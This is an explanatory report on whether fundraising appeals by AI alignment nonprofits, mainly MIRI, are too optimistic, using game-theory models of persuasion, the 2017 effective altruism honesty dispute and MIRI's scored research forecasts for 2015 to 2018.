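# Are year-end fundraising posts by AI alignment nonprofits too optimistic about progress?

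## What is a year-end fundraising post, and what does it promise?

A year-end fundraising post is a public post in which a nonprofit reviews its year, sets out its plans and asks readers for money, usually between late November and 31 December. Small organisations that work on AI alignment publish these posts on their own sites and often repost them on forums such as the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers can question them in the comments. An appeal is any public post in which an organisation asks readers for donations, whatever else it contains.

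AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that pursue what their makers intend, even once they are more capable than people. Computers do exactly what people program them to do, so a capable system with a badly specified goal can pursue it in harmful ways. Soares (2015) gave the example of a system that searches for a cancer cure and ranks kidnapping humans for experiments as its best plan.

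### MIRI's changes of course

Much of the evidence on these posts comes from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, which is nearly the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In a later history of its strategy, MIRI says it focused on building a community around existential risk from about 2006 to 2012, on mathematical research from 2013, and on engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020.

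The mathematical programme, known as agent foundations, studies how an ideal reasoner would think and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than its surroundings and not cleanly separated from them. A typical product is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2017 MIRI added new research directions, in which engineers would write software to test the researchers' intuitions. In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described one theme as a search for new foundations for optimization that would provide an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains today's neural networks through repeated small corrections. Soares gave no technical details because MIRI had decided to keep most new results internal unless it saw a specific reason to release them. The post lists drawbacks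 of that policy, including that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.

Three years into the project he had been most excited about, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and in 2023 shifted its priorities toward policy and public communication. Its next December fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) sought money mainly to warn the public and policymakers about superintelligence, though MIRI still supported a small amount of technical research. By autumn 2026 it was publishing policy memos and running a news channel about AI. The evidence is limited because MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. Its formal drives for a mainly technical programme therefore end in 2019, and donors since then have paid for a different kind of result.

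### Why appeals cluster in December

About a third of all charitable giving happens in December, according to Marketplace's *The economy matters for Giving Tuesday, too* (2026). NonProfit PRO's *M+R Benchmarks 2026* (2026) reports that December's share of online gifts to nonprofits was 37% in 2025, with 4% on 31 December alone, although the calendar that year moved one large giving day from November into December. Many nonprofits depend on the surge to reach their budget targets, according to Pollard and Sanders's *Most Americans aren't making year-end charitable contributions, poll finds* (2025), which also reports that most US adults plan no year-end gift.

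Tax law is one reason for the date. To deduct a gift from a given year's income, a US donor must make it by 31 December of that year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Charitable Contributions*. The deduction has generally been open only to people who itemize (list their deductions individually) instead of taking a standard amount. From tax year 2026, other taxpayers may be able to deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Tips for tracking charitable donations* (2026). The deadline therefore now matters to more small donors.

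The season opens with GivingTuesday, a day of coordinated giving on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving. The 92nd Street Y in New York started it in 2012, and the organisation that now runs it estimates that Americans gave $4.4 billion on the day in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans gave $4.4 billion on GivingTuesday as participation rose from last year* (2026). Some charities use the day to launch their year-end campaigns. For example, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a fundraiser that opened with three matching campaigns built around GivingTuesday.

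In a matching grant, a large donor promises to add money in proportion to what others give, usually up to a cap and before a deadline. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker, offered to match other donors' gifts to MIRI made by 31 December, up to $1.6 million. Donors seem to respond to deadlines, or at least to wait for them. Of the $1.80 million that individuals gave directly in that year's fundraiser, $1.29 million arrived on or after 25 December and $582,427 on the last day, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

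Alignment nonprofits usually fundraise in December, but not always. MIRI ran a large appeal in the summer of 2015. The next year it tried a single autumn drive, which raised $589,248 of its $750,000 goal, and it made up the shortfall from donors in November and December (MIRI, 2016).

How much an organisation asks for usually depends on its runway, which is how long it can operate on the money it holds. In the simplest case, this is its reserves divided by its yearly spending. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, which gives a runway of 15 months. It wanted two years of runway, or $16 million, so it set a target of $6 million. That target depends heavily on the choice of two years. MIRI planned around a runway of twelve months in 2015 and eighteen in 2017. With the same figures, it would have been $2 million short of an eighteen-month runway and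 had $2 million more than it needed for twelve months. Other organisations give a date instead. Forethought, a research nonprofit, said in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had money until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget, and sought $3.9 million for further work.

### Appeal, strategy update and annual review

Two other kinds of post contain much of the same information. A strategy update sets out an organisation's plans and the reasons for them, without a donation drive. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published that April, is a clear example. It includes a budget, a change of view about how soon advanced AI might arrive, and numerical forecasts of research progress. An annual review reports what an organisation did in a past year and sometimes grades it against earlier plans. MIRI (2018) reviewed 2017, comparing results with the April forecasts and spending with the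 budget, but the review was published only at the end of 2018, so people who donated in December 2017 did not have those grades for the year they were reading about.

These kinds of post can overlap. In late 2020 MIRI published a strategy update and held no fundraiser, but still told readers that donations were welcome. In 2024 it planned a formal fundraiser, dropped it after finding that its reserves would last just over two years, and published a short year-end post that invited donations anyway. One reader complained that the post (MIRI, 2024) gave barely any details of the year's work. A MIRI staff member agreed that it was light on details and thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper call for funds.

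A single post can also do all three jobs. MIRI (2017) published a three-part fundraising post on 1 December 2017 and filed it on its blog under both "MIRI Strategy" and "News". The first part, "What's new at MIRI", works as a short annual review of recent hires, workshops and the state of research on agent foundations. The appeal itself is in "Fundraising goals", which gives three funding targets, each tied to a rate of growth, and an estimate of runway.

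The last part, "Strategic background", is a strategy update on the largest scale. MIRI starts from a good long-run future for humanity and reasons backward, asking at each step what would most likely have led to it. The steps are a stable period in which people can make decisions without haste, an end to the acute danger from new technology, a carefully limited AI system that helps end that danger, and steering AI development toward designs that people can understand and align. MIRI placed its own research at this last step. In the newsletter announcing the post, MIRI (2017) labeled the three parts more bluntly as "News", "Goals" and "Actual goals". Several of the cautions, including a warning against expecting quick success from the new experiments, appear only in footnotes.

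### Five kinds of claim

Because the post mixes these functions, a reader who asks whether it was "too optimistic" must first choose which claim to judge. The claims fall into five kinds, some much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Kind of claim | Example from MIRI's December 2017 appeal | What an outsider can check, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Past results | MIRI had hired its first engineers and run several research workshops | Public results at once; unpublished ones only if the organisation releases them |
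| Expected research progress | New lines of research would be worth exploring through experiments | A year or more later, if the organisation said what would count as progress and publishes what it found |
| Hiring and budget plans | The research team would grow over the next two years | One to two years later, from staff lists, later posts and accounts |
| Need for money | Each funding target would permit a certain rate of growth | Reserves, from the next accounts; the effect of the extra money, only by inference |
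| Outlook for the whole problem | A chain of steps could lead to a good long-run future | Perhaps not for decades |

Hiring and budget plans are the easiest to test, since they come with numbers and dates. MIRI made its hiring plan easier to check by reporting its progress toward the 2017 goal in the next year's appeal (MIRI, 2018).

Expected research progress is much harder to assess. A progress expectation states what research or other results an organisation will achieve and by when, but appeals often leave out the date. MIRI's April 2017 forecasts were unusually exact, scoring expected progress in each of five areas from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). But they covered only public-facing research. MIRI gave no scores for the exploratory work it was about to expand, for which it sought money in December, and it kept most of the results of that work private.

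A statement of need can be accurate when published and still mislead donors about what a gift will do. MIRI's 2025 drive raised $3.4 million, including the match, toward its $6 million goal. Early in 2026, one anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI had not foreseen this and had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But the anonymous donor might have given less or elsewhere if small donors had closed the gap in December, and it is impossible to tell from financial accounts. An organisation can also play down its need. In 2017, MIRI told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to consider other projects because MIRI had a longer runway.

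A fundraising post can be pessimistic about the whole problem but optimistic about the organisation's own work. In a 2025 appeal, MIRI called the default outcome of building superintelligence lethal and also described promising signs from its own campaign. An organisation's pessimism about the problem is therefore no evidence that it is modest about its own prospects.

### Three forms of the question

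The simplest test compares an appeal's forecast with the outcome. Forecast error is the result minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too optimistic. On MIRI's five-point scale, a forecast of 3 followed by a result of 1 gives an error of −2. This test matters most to a donor who wants to know what a gift will achieve. It requires a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong and, ideally, a judge other than the forecaster, though MIRI graded its own research.

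A second test compares the appeal with another text by the same organisation, about the same work and from about the same time. MIRI's *2018 Update*, for example, appeared four days before its 2018 fundraiser opened. Neither text is neutral, however, since Soares wrote the update partly to recruit software engineers and so had reason to make the work sound attractive. If the two texts match, the appeal may be sober, or both could be rosy. Timing selection can also distort the comparison if organisations run appeals mainly in years when they have good news or firm plans. MIRI gave strong existing support as one reason for skipping its 2020 fundraiser, but it also said that it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. A comparison that uses only fundraiser years leaves out that bad year.

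The remaining form is about honesty, meaning whether the appeal was more optimistic than its writers privately were. An organisation can fail the first test but pass this one if it sincerely expects results that never come. It can also pass the first and fail this one if its staff oversell work they doubt and the work happens to succeed.

Outsiders can rarely see what people in an organisation privately believe, and those people may not agree. Soares explained in 2018 that posts under his name combined several people's writing, and that the byline meant he endorsed them. In April 2017 MIRI reported that its researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 found a median expectation of 9 years, with one person at 52. The strategy update that included the poll also included a dissent from a staff member who wanted to keep a substantial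 focus on research. Such disclosures are unusual, and the poll covered when the technology would arrive, not the prospects of MIRI's own work.

Later admissions are only weak evidence of what staff believed when they wrote an appeal, because they show what people believed at the time of the admission. In December 2019, MIRI described "steady progress" but also disappointment with the concrete results. According to MIRI's 2020 account, its senior staff grew more pessimistic about the 2017 research directions after that. An outsider would need internal notes or forecasts from the months when the appeals were running to test that account.

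## Why might an appeal overstate progress, and what restrains it?

An organisation that asks for money usually knows more about its work than its donors do, and it usually gains if they think well of that work. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this situation as a game between a sender who has private information (here, the organisation) and a receiver who reads the sender's message and then acts (here, a donor deciding how much to give). Four of their models cover most of what an appeal contains. The models differ mainly in whether the donor can check the message and in what the sender loses by sending a false one. All four assume that donors understand the organisation's motives.

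### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. In their model, the sender knows where the truth lies on a scale and wants the receiver to act as if it were somewhat higher. The receiver therefore cannot rely on exact reports. If donors took a stated number at face value, every organisation would add a little to its own, and donors would stop believing the numbers. Donors can still believe a coarser report that only places the truth in one of a few ranges.

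Suppose a research group knows its prospects on a scale from 0 to 100, while donors initially consider every score equally likely. Donors want to match their giving to the true score. The group wants them to believe a score 10 points too high, and both sides' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error. The most informative outcome has only two messages. Groups below 30 call their prospects "modest" and groups above 30 call them "promising". Donors read these words as 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A group at exactly 30 wants donors to believe 40, which is 25 points from either reading, so it has no preference between the words. A group at 35 wants donors to believe 45, which is closer to 65, so it prefers "promising". A group at 25 wants them to believe 35, which is closer to 15, so it prefers "modest".

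With a bias of 5 points, three ranges are possible, with boundaries near 13 and 47. With a bias of 25 points or more, donors learn nothing. The loss of detail hurts both sides. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both the receiver and a sender who does not yet know the truth would prefer the outcome with the most ranges.

Cheap talk makes appeals vague, but it does not make experienced donors too optimistic. When they read "promising", they estimate the group's progress at 65, which is right on average. A newcomer who takes the word in its ordinary sense could be misled, because in this example it covers seven groups in ten, including one at 31.

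### Facts that donors can check

Donors can verify some claims in an appeal, such as the number of papers published. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that sellers end up disclosing facts that buyers can check. In one example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

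Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a seller who holds many separate facts and can report or conceal each one. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose an alignment group worked on six problems but has room for only three in its appeal. If it describes one strong, one good and one fair result, a donor should assume that the other three problems went no better than fair.

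This reasoning works only if donors know that the organisation has the missing fact and could have published it. Donors can infer much less from silence when it has another explanation. After MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results internal, for example, donors could not distinguish a year without results from a year in which MIRI had withheld them.

Forecasts are a harder case, because nobody can check them when the gift is made. Grossman considered a similar problem, in which buyers cannot judge how well a car is built but will later see whether it breaks down. The seller can offer a warranty, but a donation normally carries no such guarantee. Some facts also take too much effort to explain. In Grossman's example, a doctor might need to teach a patient years of medicine to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers, and so might claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor instead.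 Similarly, an organisation that does mathematical research on AI alignment may have real results but still have to describe them to small donors in words those donors cannot check.

### When everyone inflates

Many claims in an appeal fall between these two cases. An organisation can exaggerate them, but doing so has drawbacks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes that misstating the truth places a burden on the sender, which grows ever faster with the size of the misstatement. The burden may be a penalty if someone finds out, the effort of falsifying the evidence, or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender in this model claims more than the truth. Receivers expect this and correct for it, so the inflated claims do not systematically deceive them.

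Inflation persists because the correction penalises anyone who stops. Suppose donors subtract 20 points from every organisation's stated chance of reaching a research goal:

| Organisation's own estimate | What its appeal states | What donors conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

To donors, an organisation that honestly states 60% looks the same as one that expects 40% and inflates. If donors subtract their usual 20 points, they will read the honest organisation's 60% as 40% and give it too little. They may stop doing this if they learn to trust its figures, for example after several years in which its results matched its claims. The organisation can also support the 60% with facts that donors can check.

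A fixed correction fails near the top of the scale. No organisation can claim more than 100%, so everyone above 80% would claim 100%, and donors could not distinguish 81% from 95%. Organisations just below 80% would then gain by claiming 100% too, but those further down would not, because the bigger lie would do them more harm than good. Kartik finds that some senders crowd together at the top however much lying harms them. Most statements come close to the truth when that harm is very large, but when there is almost none, many senders make the highest claims and the language becomes extremely inflated.

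Real audiences probably include some people who do not correct for exaggeration. Suppose half of donors subtract 20 points from any claim and half take it literally. If an organisation expects 60% and states 60%, donors believe 50% on average. If it states 80%, they believe 70% on average. Exaggerating raises the average by the same 20 points as before, but the average is now too high, and the donors harmed are those who take the claim literally and believe 80%.

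Laboratory experiments offer some support for this account. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, spend money to make themselves credible, or do both, and found that Kartik's model fitted the behaviour best. Senders preferred free messages, but communication through them tended to break down as the two sides' interests diverged. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiments on expert recommendations, most subjects had a limited aversion to lying. Disclosing the expert's incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice. Readers of an appeal know that the organisation wants money, which should partly protect them from overstated claims.

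### Changing the work instead of the words

An organisation can also make its progress look better without misdescribing it. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) described company managers who raise this year's earnings at the expense of later years in ways that investors cannot see. Investors use current earnings to predict future earnings, so each manager has a reason to boost them. Investors expect the boost and subtract it, so the share price is correct. But they would still subtract it if a manager stopped boosting earnings. Economists call this signal jamming, and Stein compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

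Stein gives an exact condition for how far managers go:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here b is the amount a manager borrows from next year's earnings, c′(b) is what the last dollar borrowed costs next year, r is the discount rate, π is the weight on today's share price, and α is the weight investors put on the latest earnings when they forecast. If π is zero, the manager borrows nothing. If r is 10%, π is 0.1 and α is 0.2, the manager gives up as much as $1.47 next year to show one more dollar now, even though giving up more than $1.10 is a loss.

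Suppose donors judge alignment labs each December by how many papers they have published. Every lab can rush out two extra papers in November, but will then publish three fewer the next year. Donors expect this and subtract two from each lab's count. A lab with five papers ready publishes seven and gets credit for five. If it didn't rush, it would publish five and get credit for three. All the labs would do better if none rushed. Comparing an appeal with the lab's other posts would not reveal the problem, because the appeal's count of seven would be accurate.

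The pressure should be greatest when an organisation must raise money soon and lower when its funds will last longer, since in Stein's account a firm with little spare cash cares more about its current price. It should also be lower where this year's results are a poor predictor of next year's, as in a young biotechnology firm. If α falls to 0.05 in the example above, the manager stops at $1.28. Early-stage alignment research may resemble the biotechnology firm, although donors could still put too much weight on a good year.

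This may have happened at MIRI. In its review of 2016, MIRI reported that writing up results and proposals had taken time away from research, and that Soares considered this one of the year's main mistakes. But MIRI also wanted papers in order to interest more researchers in its problems, so the review isn't evidence that fundraising was the cause.

### Sincere optimism

The people who write an appeal may believe every word of it and still be too optimistic. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take even when they know that similar projects overran. A common explanation is that planners imagine the steps of their own project and give too little weight to how long similar ones took. Research seems especially prone to this because researchers can't plan for specific obstacles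 they haven't discovered yet.

Founders and early staff also tend to be more optimistic about their idea than other researchers are. Suppose ten researchers assess an idea that has a 20% chance of success, and their estimates range from 5% to 40% and average 20%. The one at 40% is the most likely to leave a job to pursue it, and that estimate, though honest, is double the true chance. Milgrom describes the same effect in auctions, called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the value of the prize. Bidders can protect themselves by lowering their bids, and founders could likewise lower their estimates. The argument is weaker if the founder knows something that the other nine do not.

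Sincere optimism should appear in an organisation's strategy updates and internal plans as well as its appeals, whereas deliberate overstatement should be worse where money is at stake. Comparing an appeal with a similar text by the same organisation (a matched pair) can therefore help detect deliberate overstatement, but will mostly miss sincere error. A dislike of lying does not restrain people who believe what they write, so they need to compare their plans with past results, both their own and other people's.

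### Choosing which true things to mention

Accurate but selective writing covers a wide range between false claims and honest mistakes. Hoffman's *Between honesty and perjury* distinguishes factual accuracy from an intent to inform. One example is a newspaper article reporting that only a third of a panel of economists thought school vouchers would improve education. The figure was roughly right, at 36%, but the article left out that only 19% disagreed, and its headline implied that most of the economists were opposed.

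Hoffman argues that literal accuracy is enough in a court, where the opposing side has the motive and opportunity to supply what is missing. A fundraising appeal has no opposing side, so readers must rely on the organisation to volunteer unwelcome facts. Hoffman advises them to lower their trust if they catch it omitting such facts, even if it corrects the omission. Otherwise it may learn to leave out things that are harder to catch.

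How prominently an appeal reports failures matters, as well as whether it reports them. In its review of 2016, MIRI disclosed that it had won a $75,000 grant for a joint project but cancelled the project after failing to fill the research post in time. The disclosure was in a footnote to its list of the year's funding, where a careful reader could find it, but someone skimming the page would see mainly the successes.

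### What holds organisations back

Grossman assumed a seller with no past or future dealings with its customers, because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead. Small alignment nonprofits, by contrast, usually appeal to many of the same people every year. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, write that economists have long seen reputation as a private way to make people keep their word when nobody else enforces the agreement.

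MIRI had a good deal of repeat support to lose. In 2016 it retained 89% of the previous year's funders' support in dollars, compared with an average of 46% across a sample of US philanthropy. It retained only 45% of the funders themselves, which is typical. The risk of losing repeat support therefore probably restrains overstatement mainly through a core of committed donors, since an organisation has less to lose by disappointing someone who was unlikely to return.

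Reputation also works slowly in research. MIRI ran three year-end fundraisers between starting its 2017 research directions and reporting that they had largely failed.

Expert readers can react sooner. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, published assessments of MIRI and several of its papers. In its annual review, MIRI called these "generally quite critical" and also reported a $500,000 grant from the same funder. The disclosure models would predict this candour, since the criticism was already public and silence would have looked worse. They give less reason to expect candour about problems that no outsider has found.

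Staff who value candour make overstatement harder, because they may refuse to write a misleading sentence or object when a colleague writes one. In early 2017, people argued publicly about how far organisations of this kind could rely on that restraint.

### The 2017 dispute over honesty

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. In *EA Has A Lying Problem*, Constantin (2017) argued that some prominent members of the movement were too willing to trade honesty for growth. People who think their organisation does great good can justify misleading others into supporting it. Constantin objected that the same argument would work equally well for an organisation that did no good. If supporters accept this argument, claims of doing good can grow like share prices in a bubble, without anyone checking whether they are true.

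Much of Constantin's evidence came from informal comments. Ben Todd, then head of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had suggested that critics show their posts to the organisation concerned before publishing them. His colleague Robert Wiblin had defended a loose reading of a pledge to give away 10% of one's income for life.

The example closest to a fundraising claim concerned Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Constantin argued that its estimates of the benefit of vegan leafleting went far beyond the evidence. In the evaluator's own controlled study, people who received leaflets consumed no fewer animal products than people who did not. Hoffman added that the evaluator ranked the evidence for leafleting among the strongest for any method of animal advocacy on one web page, but admitted elsewhere that this evidence was extremely weak. Both statements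 could be true if the evidence for other methods was even weaker. The evaluator added a disclaimer after Constantin's post.

Todd replied that 80,000 Hours welcomed criticism and published a list of its own mistakes. He argued that false criticism can destroy an organisation, so critics should check their facts with it first, though they don't need its permission. Holly Elmore, another member of the movement, questioned the priority Constantin gave to honesty. Elmore asked how many lives the extra respect was worth if persuading less careful people to donate saved more lives.

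A few days later, Constantin (2017) withdrew part of the charge in *Response to criticism*, conceding that none of the quoted comments was a lie and that the earlier post had an inflammatory title and attributed to Todd views much more extreme than his own. Constantin still criticized Wiblin's view of promises and argued that a few bad examples can point to a wider problem. Elmore's reply seemed to support this, since it showed a respected member treating honesty as something to weigh against other benefits.

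Other replies discussed how a community treats its critics. Hoffman, who disclosed a close friendship with Constantin, thought Todd's advice was sensible but objected to asking more of critics than of supporters. Hoffman thought an organisation that wants this protection must be unusually forthcoming about evidence against itself. Raemon, in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, roughly agreed with Constantin's main points but thought Constantin's post lacked some of the cooperative spirit it called for. One commenter there had several criticisms of the movement that they were unlikely to publish because of the social consequences, and others reported the same. That commenter did not think the movement was worse than usual at accepting criticism. The disagreement lasted. Young (2022), in *EA has a lying problem [Link Post]*, still ranked Constantin's post among the best criticisms of the movement,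 while at least one reader thought it was a waste of time.

The dispute is weak evidence of how often appeals mislead, because Constantin chose examples that looked unusually bad and none came from an alignment nonprofit's fundraiser. It suggests that organisations with this audience face real consequences when readers catch them exaggerating. But the reluctance of those commenters also suggests that readers notice more problems than they report, which would make the consequences milder than they look from public debate.

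### How much does an appeal bring in?

All these incentives depend on what an organisation gains from an appeal. In 2016 MIRI held its fundraiser in the autumn and none in the winter, yet it received about $430,000 that December, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it did run winter fundraisers. Taken alone, the comparison suggests that donors give at the end of the year whether or not anyone asks them.

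There are several reasons to doubt that. The autumn drive had missed its target, so supporters had an unusual reason to give before the year ended. MIRI's own data suggested that some existing donors had waited, in which case the autumn appeal may have produced part of December's income. People outside MIRI, including two Open Philanthropy staff members and a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also gave donors a timely case for supporting it that winter.

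MIRI's income also grew 44% in 2016, from $1,584,109 to $2,285,200. At that rate, its December total would have risen from about $299,000 in 2015 to about $430,000 in 2016 even if donors had responded to appeals no differently. But one $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy accounts for most of the increase in annual income. Without it, income rose about 13%, so general growth may explain much less of the December 2016 total than a 44% rate would.

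Even a clean comparison would measure only the effect of holding a winter fundraiser, not whether more optimistic wording raises more money. To test the wording, an organisation could send a restrained account of the year to a randomly chosen half of its past donors and a more hopeful one to the rest, then compare how much each group gave.

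## How accurate were MIRI's own scored research forecasts?

The most direct test of optimism is forecast error, the result minus the forecast, and MIRI published enough numbers to calculate it for 2015 to 2018. Its average error over those years was zero, since results beat expectations in total by as much as they fell short. This figure needs some caution because MIRI graded its own work and published its expectations for 2015 and 2016 too late for outsiders to know that they came before the results.

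### How the scores worked

On MIRI's five-point scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable. Soares made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017, and he and Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, graded the results. Garrabrant made the 2018 forecasts and graded the results.

Each score depends only on the largest result in that research area. MIRI explained in its April 2017 strategy update that ten modest results in decision theory earn the same score of 3 as a single one. The scores include findings that MIRI had not yet written up but exclude research it expected to keep private.

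The table combines the April 2017 figures with those in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), which added the grades for 2017. Each cell gives the result, then the forecast.

| Research area | What it studies | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements; learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
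| Decision theory | How an agent should choose, for example when others can predict its choice | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How an agent can trust the reasoning of a more capable agent | 3 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Error tolerance | Keeping a flawed system open to correction | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Value specification | Giving a system goals that match what people want | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |

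For 2018, Garrabrant regrouped the areas. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models". Most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification became "robust delegation", the problem of building capable agents that people can trust with a task. Garrabrant also added "subsystem alignment", which concerns parts of an AI system working against each other, and a category for everything else.

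That year's results were worse. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), embedded world-models scored 1 against a forecast of 3, decision theory 2 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. Subsystem alignment and the leftover category each scored 2, as Garrabrant had forecast.

### What the averages show

| Year | Mean forecast error | Average size of miss | Forecasts published | Grades published |
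|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0.8 | July 2016 | July 2016 |
| 2016 | 0 | 1.2 | August 2016 | March 2017 |
| 2017 | +0.8 | 0.8 | April 2017 | March 2018 |
| 2018 | −0.8 | 0.8 | March 2018 | May 2019 |

Of the 20 pairs, ten had forecasts that were exactly right, six had forecasts that were too high and four had forecasts that were too low. If the pairs were independent, a rough 95% interval for the mean error would run from −0.7 to +0.7, which is wide enough to include a small lasting bias in either direction.

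The individual forecasts missed by 0.9 points on average, on a scale where the largest possible miss is 4, even though the mean error was zero. For 2016 and 2017, someone who assumed that each area would repeat its previous grade would have missed by 0.7 points on average, compared with 1.0 for Soares. Ten comparisons are too few to show that this simple rule is better, but Soares's inside knowledge gave him no visible advantage over it.

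These calculations give only a rough indication. The scores are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may represent far less progress than the step from 4 to 5. MIRI warned that three "limited" scores do not add up to one "modest" score. The pairs are also not independent, because the same few people graded them and one discovery can raise the score in several areas. Without two upward surprises, both in Vingean reflection, the overall mean would be −0.33 instead of zero.

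### Where the forecasts were too high

The 2016 misses followed MIRI's change of priorities. That August, MIRI planned to devote about half of its research effort to a new agenda on AI systems resembling present-day machine learning. The agenda dealt mainly with error tolerance and value specification. Soares forecast modest progress in both, but they scored 1 and 2. Vingean reflection, which MIRI had made a lower priority, scored 4 against a forecast of 1.

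MIRI attributed the shortfall partly to the new work being preliminary and partly to the time its researchers had spent writing. But error tolerance had also fallen two points short in 2015. *2015 in review* (2016) conceded that corrigibility, the problem of designing a system that accepts correction, might be harder than MIRI had thought. It then gave reasons for renewed optimism, including recent progress on logical uncertainty. Soares forecast a 3 again, and the result was again a 1.

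Soares cut the forecast for 2017 to 1, but the result was 2. By the end of that year, the researchers working on the machine learning agenda had moved to other projects, and MIRI had found the agenda less obviously tractable than its other work.

MIRI's 2016 forecasts were too high for its newest work, though the average for the year showed no error. This matters to donors because an organisation that wants to grow will often ask for money to expand its newest work. However, two areas in one year are too few to establish a rule.

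### Logical induction

Most of the good news in 2016 came from one discovery. Ordinary probability theory has trouble with mathematics because it treats anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic as already certain of every theorem that follows from them. Real reasoners have limited time and must guess about statements they have not proved.

MIRI wanted a method of assigning probabilities that met two demands. The probabilities should respect known logical relations, so if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1. They should also respect observed patterns. For example, after seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should treat 3 and 8 as equally likely in a distant position, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found a separate algorithm for each demand, but the two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant then found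 a way to satisfy both demands, which MIRI called logical induction.

The method works like a prediction market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays out if someone proves the statement, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. A slow process of deduction keeps revealing new theorems. In its explanation for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines the method by the condition that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make an unlimited profit.

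Suppose a share pays $1 if its claim is true, and shares in "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" each sell for 60 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the program cannot output both numbers. If the market kept mispricing shares this way, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices must eventually reflect the logical relation between the claims.

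The same condition forces prices to reflect patterns. If the market always priced "this distant digit of π is a 5" at 30 cents, and 5 turned up one time in ten, a trader who kept selling would earn an average of 20 cents a share. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, at least until someone can compute the digit. The condition still allows any finite number of bad prices, so it does not guarantee good estimates by a particular date.

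A logical inductor can also assign reasonable probabilities to statements about its own beliefs without paradox. This helped with several old problems about whether a reasoner can trust itself, and it accounts for most of the surprise in Vingean reflection that year. The same discovery therefore led to both the 5 in logical uncertainty and the 4 in Vingean reflection.

Researchers still use logical induction. *Math for AI safety* applies it to a program that, while still searching for a proof, must estimate whether its opponent will cooperate. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) includes it among several designs in which simple traders jointly solve a problem. A decade of use suggests that the top grade for 2016 was reasonable as a judgement about theory, but it is not evidence that logical induction has made any AI system safer.

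### Late forecasts and merged categories

Soares wrote down the 2015 expectations in 2016, while looking back on the year's progress, and MIRI published them that July beside the grades. People who reconstruct an expectation afterward may remember it as closer to the outcome than it was, so the errors for 2015 are the least trustworthy of the four years.

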